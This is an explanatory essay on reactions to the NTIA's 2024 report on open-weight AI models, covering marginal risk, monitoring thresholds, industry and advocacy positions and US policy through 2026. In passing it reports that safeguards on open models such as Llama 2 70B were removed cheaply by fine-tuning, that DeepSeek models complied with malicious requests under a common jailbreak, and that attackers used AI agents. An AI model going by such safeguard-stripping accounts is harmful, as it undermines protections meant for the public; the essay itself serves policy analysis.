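# Reactions to the NTIA's 2024 report on open-weight AI models

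## What the report recommended

On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised President Biden not to restrict developers, for the time being, from publishing the weights of their most powerful AI models. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), recommended that the government instead watch for specific dangers and keep the option of imposing restrictions if they materialise. People on different sides of the debate over open models have since used the report in quite different ways, partly because it recommended much more than holding off on restrictions.

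### Model weights and why nobody can recall them

An AI model uses a very long series of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves, so anyone who has the file of weights can in effect run the model. Many companies keep that file private and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can then download, run and modify it. Press reports often call such models "open source", a term that strictly requires more than the weights.

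According to NTIA, publishing a model's weights lets users fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, with far less money and skill than building one from scratch. This helps small firms and university laboratories, but it also lets malicious users remove the model's safeguards and share the altered copy. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which keeps medical or financial data private but also hides misuse from the developer.

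The developer also cannot undo a release. A hosting site can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that leaves no single party in control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that there is no way to roll back every copy and that a developer who finds a flaw cannot make users install the fix. Users can trick closed models into giving forbidden answers ("jailbreaking"), but a company that hosts its own model can at least screen what people send to it.

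### The order and the consultation

The report began with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6, in the Federal Register (2023), starts from both halves of the problem: wide availability of weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation and also substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the official who heads NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and submit a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. (The order outlived the report by only a few months. By January 2025 a new administration had revoked it and, according to the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review everything agencies had done under it.)

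The task covered "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples include helping non-experts build weapons and automating cyberattacks. NTIA conceded that the size threshold suited the technology poorly. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, is too small to qualify, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

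On 26 February 2024, NTIA requested public comments by 27 March. The request (Federal Register, 2024) raised several of the report's later themes, including how long after a closed model an open one of similar performance appears, whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, and whether the amount of computing used in training will remain a useful measure of risk. In a notice of 5 April, NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. Commenters wrote these four months before the report came out, so they show what commenters wanted from NTIA rather than how they reacted to its decisions.

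### Three options and a finding that cuts both ways

NTIA considered three courses of action. One was to restrict model weights by banning their publication for certain classes of model, controlling exports, licensing firms, or requiring developers to widen access in stages. NTIA thought this might help, for instance by keeping models trained on biological data away from people who want to design weapons. But it also thought restrictions would reduce outside scrutiny and safety research, and could drive talent and investment abroad. It noted that the risks would persist despite US restrictions if other capable countries kept allowing publication. Some commenters had also argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights.

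Alternatively, the government could accept openness or promote it through subsidies and procurement rules. This would put the least regulatory burden on developers, but NTIA objected that it would leave the government less able to understand new risks or prepare for them.

NTIA chose a course between these options, in which the government would continuously evaluate the models and build the capacity to respond. It acknowledged that monitoring would need significant public investment and impose costs on companies, especially small ones. Done badly, monitoring could use up public money without reducing the risks much. As in the openness option, NTIA also wanted the government to keep supporting open models, possibly with subsidies, while it monitored them.

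NTIA wrote that, as of July 2024, the evidence was not sufficient to conclude that restrictions were "currently appropriate, nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future." It did not find that open models are safe. Nor did it find that they do more good than harm, because it held that the technology was changing too fast to say whether the added risks or the added benefits were greater. It argued for waiting because a prohibition would cut off much of the evidence that researchers and regulators need to settle the question.

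### Marginal risk

NTIA set out to measure "marginal" risk, meaning the risk that publishing weights adds to what closed models and other existing technologies already make possible. For example, an open-weight model adds marginal risk if it gives someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen working help that they could not get from a search engine or a closed model. When judging restrictions, NTIA also required that the new model be riskier than the open-weight models already in circulation, because a restriction works best on weights that nobody has yet released.

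NTIA rejected the reading that the concept permits publishing anything similar to what is already available, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

NTIA stated flatly that no current model, open or closed, gave any uplift over information on the internet for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But on the same page it said it was unclear how open models, closed models and search engines compared, and it asked for more research, so the first statement should probably carry less weight than its wording suggests.

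Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they can say little about the next ones. NTIA acknowledged that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify restricting future models "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released."

### How active monitoring would work

NTIA's answer to the timing problem was a routine of three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it.

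For the first step, NTIA wanted the government to keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible policy responses. A leading indicator is a measurable sign of something open-weight models cannot do yet but will. Some indicators are technical, such as the ability of AI agents to act on the world outside the computer. Others are social, such as how easily people can buy a physical material that would be dangerous when combined with AI.

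In the second step, officials would compare the indicators with their thresholds. NTIA advised against relying only on a model's size or training computation, because better methods make any such figure obsolete. It listed other factors to weigh, including the training data, the number of people using the model, and its measured performance on particular tasks.

In the third step, the government "should consider" intervening when an indicator reaches its threshold, but intervention is not automatic. NTIA also set a second test, that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The government could respond without restricting the weights, for example by controlling laboratory materials or improving filters for fraudulent email.

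The report's appendix contains one worked example, the risk that AI models increase the number of people able to make a weapon, and so the chance that a malicious person inside the United States makes and uses one. The two indicators are how much expertise a person still needs with a model's help and where that person can get the materials. Experts would estimate the first partly by "red-teaming" leading models, which means trying to get dangerous help from them. They would then look up the two results in a grid.

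| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights or materials | materials |
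| Specialist supplier, light regulation | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights, materials or fine-tuning | weights or materials | do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | weights | weights | do nothing | do nothing |

In the grid, "weights" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with data such as biological data.

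If a model enables someone with a relevant master's degree to make the weapon using legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, then under the grid the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the materials are heavily regulated, the entry for the same person is "do nothing". But if a later model enables a hobbyist to make the weapon, the only option listed is restricting weights. Restricting weights appears in eleven of the sixteen cells, even though the report advised against it in 2024.

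NTIA presented the template as an illustration of how decisions might work and left the real thresholds to subject-matter experts. The template's levels are categories of people and suppliers, with no test scores, success rates, head counts or dates attached, and NTIA did not say which cell the models of 2024 belonged in. Its recommendations also set no deadline for writing the real thresholds, an omission that critics later raised.

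### The policymaking runway and the government's capacity

This approach depends on officials spotting a dangerous capability before it reaches open-weight models. NTIA reasoned that such capabilities usually appear in leading closed models first, and it called the time before open-weight models catch up the "policymaking runway". A shorter runway gives the government less time to respond. If in January a closed model became able to guide a hobbyist through making a weapon, and open-weight models caught up in October, the government would have nine months to test the finding, choose a response and put it into effect. After October, restricting weights might be too late, because nobody may be able to remove the capability from circulation.

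NTIA did not measure how far open models trailed closed ones, and wrote only that they were likely to catch up within months or years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the UK's AI institute, AISI, had found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Much as NTIA did, AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

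NTIA preferred active monitoring to restrictions, but it admitted that, as of July 2024, the government was not equipped to monitor many of the risks from these models or to deal with them effectively. Building that capacity was a significant part of its recommendation, and it called for hiring technical specialists, social scientists and lawyers. The government still had to build most of this capacity, though Biden's order already required certain developers to hand over the results of their safety testing, and the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, planned to test leading models before and after deployment.

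### Compulsory audits, testing and restrictions

NTIA also wanted the government to encourage and, "where appropriate and where authority exists", require audits of certain closed models by independent auditors or the government itself. It cared most about closed models more capable than any open one, since these show what open models will be able to do later. The audits would therefore place part of the burden of monitoring open-weight models on companies that do not release any.

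NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which open-weight models should be tested before their developers release the weights, and that the test results be made public as far as possible. It did not write the criteria. Neither this recommendation nor the one on compulsory audits appears in the fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued the same day.

If the evidence crossed the thresholds, NTIA wrote, the government could require a license before release, allow public access only to hosted versions of a model, or, at the extreme, ban public distribution entirely, including closed access. It could also require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA wrote that such measures would heavily burden the open-weight ecosystem and should require significant evidence of risk. It added that they would work only to the extent that other countries adopted similar ones.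 It suggested that the authority might come from existing export-control law or a new act of Congress, but did not examine in detail whether the government already had the power.

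## The case made by those who welcomed the report

Most of the groups that welcomed the report already favoured open models, and several had written to NTIA during the consultation. They agreed that the government should not restrict weights in 2024, but for different reasons, and some wanted far more regulation than others.

### Competition

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote that it had started out by bringing competition to the browser market and now saw similar market concentration in AI. In *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, Mozilla agreed with NTIA that open models can lower barriers to entry and take some control of the market away from a few large developers, but repeated the agency's caveat that open weights alone will not bring lasting competition. Mozilla therefore wanted public investment in open source AI as well as freedom from restrictions. The government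 technology news site MeriTalk quoted Jenn Taylor Hodges, Mozilla's head of US policy, as hoping that federal money would make open source AI "a true counterweight to Big Tech."

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, put more weight on small businesses and science. It listed open models that it thought were already speeding up research, including Meta's Llama and ESM-Fold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It was also pleased that the report was consistent with a recent statement by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, which had concluded that open-weight models could drive innovation, reduce costs and give consumers more choice.

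The FTC statement was a blog post by the agency's technology staff. They published it on 10 July 2024, according to TechFreedom's *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024), so it was not a reaction to NTIA's report. Jung, in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC’s August Open Commission Meeting*, praised the post but noted that the staff had described risks as well as benefits. The Alliance quoted only the benefits. (The FTC later took the post down, as Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reported, citing Wired.)

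Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, described the economic benefits of open models in a speech to start-up founders on 25 July, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024). A start-up that builds on an open model can spend its money on its product instead of on training, and the owner of a closed model cannot suddenly raise the price the start-up pays for access. But Khan warned that a company can use openness to draw in developers and then close its models once they depend on it, or attach a license that stops users from competing with it. She also saw a serious risk that criminals would use open models, and pointed out that people were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of others without their consent.

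In the report's chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, NTIA was less confident than the supporters and called the effect of open weights on competition uncertain. It thought they were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, because few organisations have the computing power to train such models. One company expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had only hundreds. The competition argument is therefore stronger for firms that build products on someone else's model than for firms that want to train a rival model.

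### Scrutiny, research and civil rights

On the day the report came out, Nick Garcia, senior policy counsel at the consumer-rights group Public Knowledge, argued that open models are central to what researchers have learned about bias in AI and about why models give the answers they do. Garcia read the report as finding that many of the arguments for restrictions lack concrete evidence. Prem Trivedi, policy director of the Open Technology Institute, praised NTIA the same day for concentrating on marginal risk. In New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), Trivedi called collecting evidence the right starting point for policy.

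Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, went further than NTIA, which had declined to say whether the risks or the benefits were greater. In a statement that MeriTalk quoted, he contrasted the lack of evidence of new risks with "much clearer evidence of benefits", including the availability of AI to historically marginalised communities.

Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), wanted the most regulation of any of these supporters. In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024) valued open models partly because outsiders can test them for discrimination when employers, landlords or lenders use them. But he warned that competition among applications may matter little if a few companies still control other stages of development. He also noted that the FTC had cautioned companies against "open-washing", or misrepresenting how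 open their models are.

Venzke argued that holding off on restrictions did not give open models "a free pass". The government could enforce existing civil rights law, require testing and audits throughout a model's development and use, and pass privacy legislation. It should ban particular uses, such as facial recognition or discriminatory hiring software, where it could not reduce the harm. This approach suits harms like biased hiring, where a regulator can find the employer and order it to stop. It offers less protection against someone who runs a downloaded model in private to plan a single catastrophic attack, because the authorities could probably act only afterwards.

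### American influence abroad

Brian Chau focused mainly on China in *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, published in his newsletter From the New World. He argued that the United States cannot expect a large and permanent research lead over China, any more than sanctions could have kept the Soviet Union out of space. In his view, it should instead make sure that the best AI products on the world market are American, and open-weight models help because people everywhere can adopt them. Chau was glad that NTIA had counted geopolitical benefits, which other agencies had largely ignored.

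Chau also praised NTIA for recognising that building a weapon is often harder than learning how to build one. He liked the grid of expertise and materials, even though he opposes restrictions and most of its cells list restricting weights as an option. But he doubted some of the entries and asked whether restricting information works better than changing the supply chain.

Chau disagreed with Public Knowledge and the ACLU about bias. Public Knowledge and Venzke wanted openness partly so that outsiders could find bias and developers could correct it. NTIA had written that open weights make it much easier to test models for discrimination. Chau replied that a regulator can judge unequal outcomes without seeing the weights, and pointed out that the discrimination lawsuit in NTIA's report concerned a closed program for screening job applicants. Chau also feared that the government would push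 developers to build its political views into their models, and wanted open weights partly so that users could undo such choices, including some corrections for bias.

Chau rejected the term "dual-use," arguing that nearly every strategic technology has both civilian and military uses. A phone's transmitter, for example, differs little from the one in a remotely controlled bomb. Chau also found no scientific basis for the threshold of tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA largely agreed.

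### Monitoring, or only the absence of restrictions

Supporters also differed in how much they cared about monitoring. Mozilla welcomed NTIA's plans to support outside research, increase transparency and build government expertise. Garcia thought monitoring would let the government adapt as new risks emerged. Venzke considered the investment in staff and infrastructure the report's most important recommendation and thought the government needed to act on it soon.

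The AI Alliance approvingly quoted the recommendation to monitor, but did not discuss how to carry it out and spent most of its statement on the benefits of openness. The remarks MeriTalk quoted from Bankston concern only the absence of restrictions. Chau was interested in how officials would assess weapons risks, but mostly welcomed the report as a sign that the administration would not act against open models soon.

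The statements from Mozilla, the AI Alliance, Public Knowledge and New America do not mention NTIA's proposals to require audits of some closed models and to test some open-weight ones before release. Public Knowledge said NTIA recommended monitoring "without restricting" publication, but did not say that NTIA had kept the option of restrictions later. Anyone who read only these statements would have thought the report friendlier to open models than it was.

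### Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

In a March 2024 comment to NTIA, Meta, the developer of the Llama models, had asked the government to keep restrictions on open models to a minimum and not to introduce "hard law at this time". It recommended judging all models by how responsibly their developers deploy them, whether or not the weights are public. It argued that restrictions would leave a gap for other countries to fill with models that might not reflect American values. Meta also rejected training computation as a measure of risk, because people can fine-tune a small model to do dangerous things with much less computing power.

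Meta wrote in its comment that not every model should be open, and it had held back Audiobox, a speech generator that people might use to impersonate others. It conceded that problems in open models can be harder to fix because the developer cannot issue patches. It also asked for standard tests and thresholds, set with the help of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to guide companies in deciding "how and whether" to release a model. NTIA later proposed thresholds as well, but as points at which the government would consider intervening.

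Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a bolder case in an essay published with Llama 3.1, a week before NTIA's report. Meta called the largest version, Llama 3.1 405B, the first open source model to reach the frontier. According to a summary in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because many people can examine them. He also argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power could keep malicious users in check. He said that keeping weights secret would not preserve a lead over China, because China would steal them anyway.

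Transformer objected that users can easily undo the safety measures that Meta adds before release. The campaigner Andrea Miotti replied to Zuckerberg's argument about theft that "his solution is to just give it to them for free". Theft does weaken the case for closed models somewhat, but Miotti had a point. If Chinese intelligence steals a model, one government gains it, whereas publishing the model also gives it to criminals and individuals who could never have stolen it. Zuckerberg's argument about computing power is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological threats. A bank with more computers than its attackers may find its software flaws first, but more computers would not necessarily stop someone from releasing a pathogen.

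Meta's comment and Zuckerberg's essay both predate the report, so they show what Meta wanted from NTIA, not what it thought of the result. Meta belonged to the AI Alliance, which welcomed the report, but that statement came from the group rather than from Meta itself. A search found no reaction to the report from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning that summer against California's AI safety bill SB 1047. The firm's later essay, *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, is about Chinese competition and states that 80% of developers who build with open source tools use Chinese ones.

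### What a lack of evidence can support

Many supporters argued that nobody had shown that open-weight models add much risk, so the government should not interfere with their release. NTIA concluded only that the government should not restrict weights yet.

A lack of evidence proves more when people have looked harder. If experts test whether a model can help make weapons and find no evidence that it can, that is a good reason to let its developer publish it, but a much weaker reason to assume that next year's untested models will be safe to publish. The evidence was also thinner for weapons than for the fraud and sexual imagery Khan described, which already had victims. The dispute over weapons concerned what models might do later.

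The government can also correct a mistaken delay more easily than a mistaken approval. If it delays a model's release, it can allow it a few months later, and users lose the benefit of the model for that time, but it cannot get the weights back after they are released.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the same logic could justify holding back every new model, since no test rules out a danger that nobody has thought of. A ban would also cut off much of the evidence, as NTIA had argued, and might achieve only a delay. Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models, had told NTIA during the consultation that an open equivalent had followed every recent prominent closed model. For example, by 2022 Meta had released OPT and a research collaboration had released BLOOM, both open counterparts to OpenAI's closed GPT-3.

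These replies are stronger arguments against a permanent ban than against a pause while experts test a particular model. The evidence available in July 2024 was a fair reason not to restrict the models of that time. For later models, it supported only postponing the decision, which makes sense if somebody gathers evidence in the meantime. Venzke came closest to this view by insisting that the government pay for the capacity to monitor.

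### The letter of July 2026

Two years later, many of the same organisations were again trying to prevent restrictions. Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026) described growing speculation that the Trump administration would limit open models for security reasons and to counter the popularity of Chinese ones. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups published a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz signed it, as did Microsoft, IBM and Palantir.

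OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not initially sign the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) observed that these leaders in closed models had the most to gain from a crackdown on open ones. But OpenAI soon signed, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. A company's interest in selling closed models evidently did not determine whether it signed.

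The signatories repeated much of the 2024 argument, writing that open weights let small firms and universities use advanced AI, keep prices down and allow outsiders to find flaws. Like Mozilla in 2024, they asked for public support, including access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. They put more emphasis than earlier supporters had on the danger of relying on a few closed models, which attackers could breach and which could fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's output, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

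The letter's title referred to national leadership, which had been Chau's main theme in 2024. The letter did not name China, but its signatories warned that premature restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". They did not mention civil rights or marginal risk, or ask the government to monitor anything.

On 4 August the White House showed leading technology companies a plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models. The plan exempted American open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Hess added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the reviews would cover closed models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and that an exempt open model might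 still face review later if it made a leap in capability. It is unclear whether the letter influenced the plan. Unlike the White House, NTIA had not exempted open-weight models from testing.

The signatories acknowledged that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Meta had admitted in 2024 that it could not patch an open model. Hugging Face had emphasised that a hosting site can add warnings, limit access or delete a model, but conceded that updating or removing one is harder once people share it through torrents.

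The signatories nevertheless opposed a prohibition, because defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. This argument is most persuasive in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it. But the signatories also favoured protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas NTIA had proposed leading indicators so that officials could act before harm occurred. If the government waits until someone has demonstrated the harm with a published model, the developer can, by the signatories' own account, no longer control the weights.

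## The case that monitoring without fixed thresholds was not enough

Some commenters who wrote to NTIA in early 2024 feared that open-weight models would eventually help people cause mass casualties. *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), published on 29 March by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked the government to get better at forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive and to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Four months later, NTIA recommended something close to the first request and put off a decision on the second.

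A search found no statement from the Center for AI Policy about the finished report, which seems to have drawn little public criticism in the following weeks. The trade site DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses ‘open’ AI models* (2024) warned that a model's release could not be undone if a risk caught regulators unaware. In August CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, mentioned unnamed critics who thought open models would help adversaries. Shakeel Hashim's newsletter Transformer led that week with Senate votes on AI bills and with AI companies' patchy record of keeping their promises to the White House, and none of its headlines named the report.

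The objection to NTIA's plan therefore has to draw on comments written before the report and on NTIA's own admissions. Some of the commenters wanted less than the objection would require.

### Why a restriction has to come first

In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the release of weights "effectively irreversible". Withers added that a model can become more dangerous after release, because people find new techniques and tools that unlock abilities nobody had noticed.

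Withers gave cyberattacks as an example. The models of early 2024 were poor at sophisticated attacks, partly because the most useful training data, such as working exploits and records of how people developed them, is rarely public. A government with a private collection of exploits could download a model and fine-tune it on them. Testers without similar data could examine the same model before release and find nothing alarming.

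The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) described a similar problem in biology. As a precaution, the developers of Evo, a model that designs DNA, RNA and proteins, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals and plants) out of its training data. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The episode was no threat in itself, because those viruses are not known to cause disease and researchers use them to deliver gene therapies. But it suggests that outsiders can put back what a developer has left out. The Center also cited MIT researchers who spent about $200 on computing to remove the safeguards that stopped Llama 2 70B from answering questions about virology.

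NTIA did not dispute any of this, and it too thought that restrictions work best before release.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security concluded that the government should plan for greater model capability "rather than wait for it to arrive". It accepted that the evidence of danger was weak at the time. In several small studies, people with a leading language model were not significantly better at planning a biological attack than people with only a search engine. Experts with GPT-4 did score higher on all five measures of planning in OpenAI's study, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the studies had tested a model deliberately trained on virology papers, or a language model combined with a biological design tool such as Evo. Laboratory work was also getting easier to automate or outsource, so a good plan might matter more in future.

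### What officials would need to settle in advance

If a restriction works only before release, a warning is useful only if officials can act on it before then. They need to know which finding should make them act, which agency must act, and what law allows it. NTIA left these decisions for later.

The NTIA report proposed thresholds but did not set them. Its further test was whether the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, a comparison NTIA had been unable to make in July 2024 because the models were changing so fast. Perhaps the most serious weakness in the plan is that officials would probably face the same difficulty even after an indicator reached its threshold, since the models are still changing.

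The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was more specific about what to look for. It wanted policy to focus on models that could make it substantially faster or easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. People could still disagree about what counts as "substantially", but testers would at least know which experiments to run.

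NTIA was also vague about who would decide. In its worked example, "the government agency responsible for managing the risk scenario" picks from a grid of options and may recommend none of them. NTIA wrote that several agencies already monitored AI risks with their own techniques and should be deferred to in their own fields. Deferring to their expertise makes sense, but it leaves open whether any of them would have a duty to act.

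NTIA had also left open the question of legal power. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought the Commerce Department already had significant authority to restrict software and data that pose biosecurity risks, and it asked the government to consider whether narrow export controls might be justified in the future. So the Center, like NTIA, was not asking for restrictions in 2024, and differed mainly in wanting the government to work out the response beforehand.

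The law matters because of the commenters' First Amendment argument. If the government tried to stop a release under a power that no court had considered, the developer could sue, and a judge might suspend the restriction during the case. The developer could then publish the weights, and the government could not get them back even if it later won.

The time available may be short. The government took nine months to go from Biden's order to NTIA's recommendations, longer than the lag the UK's AISI now estimates for cyber capabilities. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, but usually through an agency that already has the power to act and knows it is responsible.

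### The reply that early thresholds would measure the wrong thing

A defender of NTIA can answer that a threshold written in 2024 would have rested on poor measures. The executive order had already tried a size limit, and a rule based on it would have restricted Llama 2 70B but allowed the smaller Llama 3 model that often outperformed it.

Some biological models also fall below the order's size limit. Evo has 7 billion parameters, and NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions. NTIA also pointed out that people use open-weight models well below the limit to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. A limit low enough to cover these models would also cover many harmless ones.

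Thresholds based on what a model can do are better, but they are not easy to write either. GPT-4's results in the OpenAI study would have triggered a rule that restricts a model for any improvement in bioweapons planning, but not a rule that requires a statistically significant improvement. Small studies often miss real effects, so requiring significance might have let a dangerous model pass, while acting on any improvement could have blocked a model because of chance variation among a few dozen people.

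A mistaken threshold could also last, because officials may find it hard to change once it is in law. Companies can then design their models to stay just under it.

These are good reasons not to fix a number permanently in 2024, but weaker reasons to have no threshold at all. The government could have adopted provisional thresholds, stated in terms of what a person can do with a model's help, and reviewed them every six months. NTIA's own grid shows roughly what they might look like. The reply about measurement also doesn't apply to the other gaps, because Congress or the President could have named a responsible agency and clarified its legal power without knowing how to measure a model's danger.

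A stronger objection to fixed thresholds is that American ones bind only Americans. NTIA had warned of this, and the problem has grown since 2024, as more of the best open-weight models now come from China.

### What became of the plan

When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he also ended the mandatory reporting of safety tests, which NTIA had counted on for evidence.

The Commerce Department did set one threshold for model weights. In the last week of the Biden administration, its export-control bureau issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted open-weight models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

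NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept testing models, with more emphasis on national security and foreign competition. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House encouraged open-source and open-weight models and treated the decision to release a model as the developer's.

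That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights. It found that they were less capable than the best American models and, when testers used a common jailbreak, complied with malicious requests far more often. If closed models can do more, the open ones add little marginal risk. But an attacker might get help from DeepSeek's models with much less effort, and could run them without a company monitoring their use.

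The evaluation was close to what NTIA had meant by collecting evidence, but there was no rule about what should follow from it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that officials considered several measures against Chinese models in 2025. One was an executive order that would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed putting developers on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence, and security agencies discussed an advisory against using the models. Axios described all of these as options officials could still take up.

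The White House's voluntary review framework of August 2026 did not fill the gap. Axios reported that it explicitly rules out reading anything in it as a restriction on open models "once they've been released". That wording leaves room, at least in theory, for action before release, the only time a restriction could do much. But the framework excludes open models from review, so it gives officials no routine way to find out that they should act. Xinhua reported a possible exception for a leap in capability but did not say how large the leap would have to be.

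Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, because it relies on cooperation. He said officials were still negotiating separately over restrictions on the use of Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the treatment of open models could help Chinese companies.

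None of these measures, as published or reported, includes a threshold at which the federal government would restrict open weights. One may still exist, since the framework is unpublished and an agency may have drafted thresholds internally. But developers cannot plan around an unpublished threshold, and outside experts cannot check it.

### A shorter runway

Commenters in 2024 disagreed about how far open models trailed closed ones. NTIA quoted the Center for AI Policy's estimate of about a year and a half, which was based on benchmark scores. Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which makes open image models, said Meta's Llama 2 70B took about eight months to rival OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Meta thought nobody could give a general estimate, and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, said the answer depended mostly on funding,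 which could vanish if a few rich backers changed their minds.

Withers expected the lag to grow because training a leading model would soon cost more than $1 billion, companies had stopped publishing their methods, and good training data was running short. Mistral had released the weights of its earlier flagship models but had recently kept Mistral Large closed.

That has not happened so far, at least in the areas people have measured. AISI recently estimated the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at less than a year. These estimates are based on different tests, so it is unclear exactly how much the lag has shrunk since 2024, but there is no sign in them that it has widened. Chinese developers are probably a large part of the reason. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between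 the best open models and the best Chinese ones.

A short lag strengthens the objection to NTIA's plan, since officials have less time to settle questions they left open. It also makes American restrictions less useful. If a Chinese company will publish a similar model within months, stopping an American release only delays access to such a model until then. The delay could still be worthwhile if hospitals or software companies use it to prepare.

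NTIA wanted the risk of each release measured against the open models already in circulation. By that measure, an American model that only matches Kimi K3 adds little risk, even if Kimi K3 is itself dangerous. A series of releases could each pass this test and still leave the public facing much more risk than before.

Withers had suggested a sort of moving threshold that takes foreign competition into account. While the United States was ahead, it could encourage the spread of models close to or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents and discourage the spread of the most advanced American ones. Chinese open models are now so good that this policy would probably allow nearly every open model American companies want to release. It would matter mainly if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google decided to publish the weights of its best model.

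### Evidence of misuse in 2026

Much of the 2024 argument concerned harms that had not happened yet, but there is now more evidence about cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers paired automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

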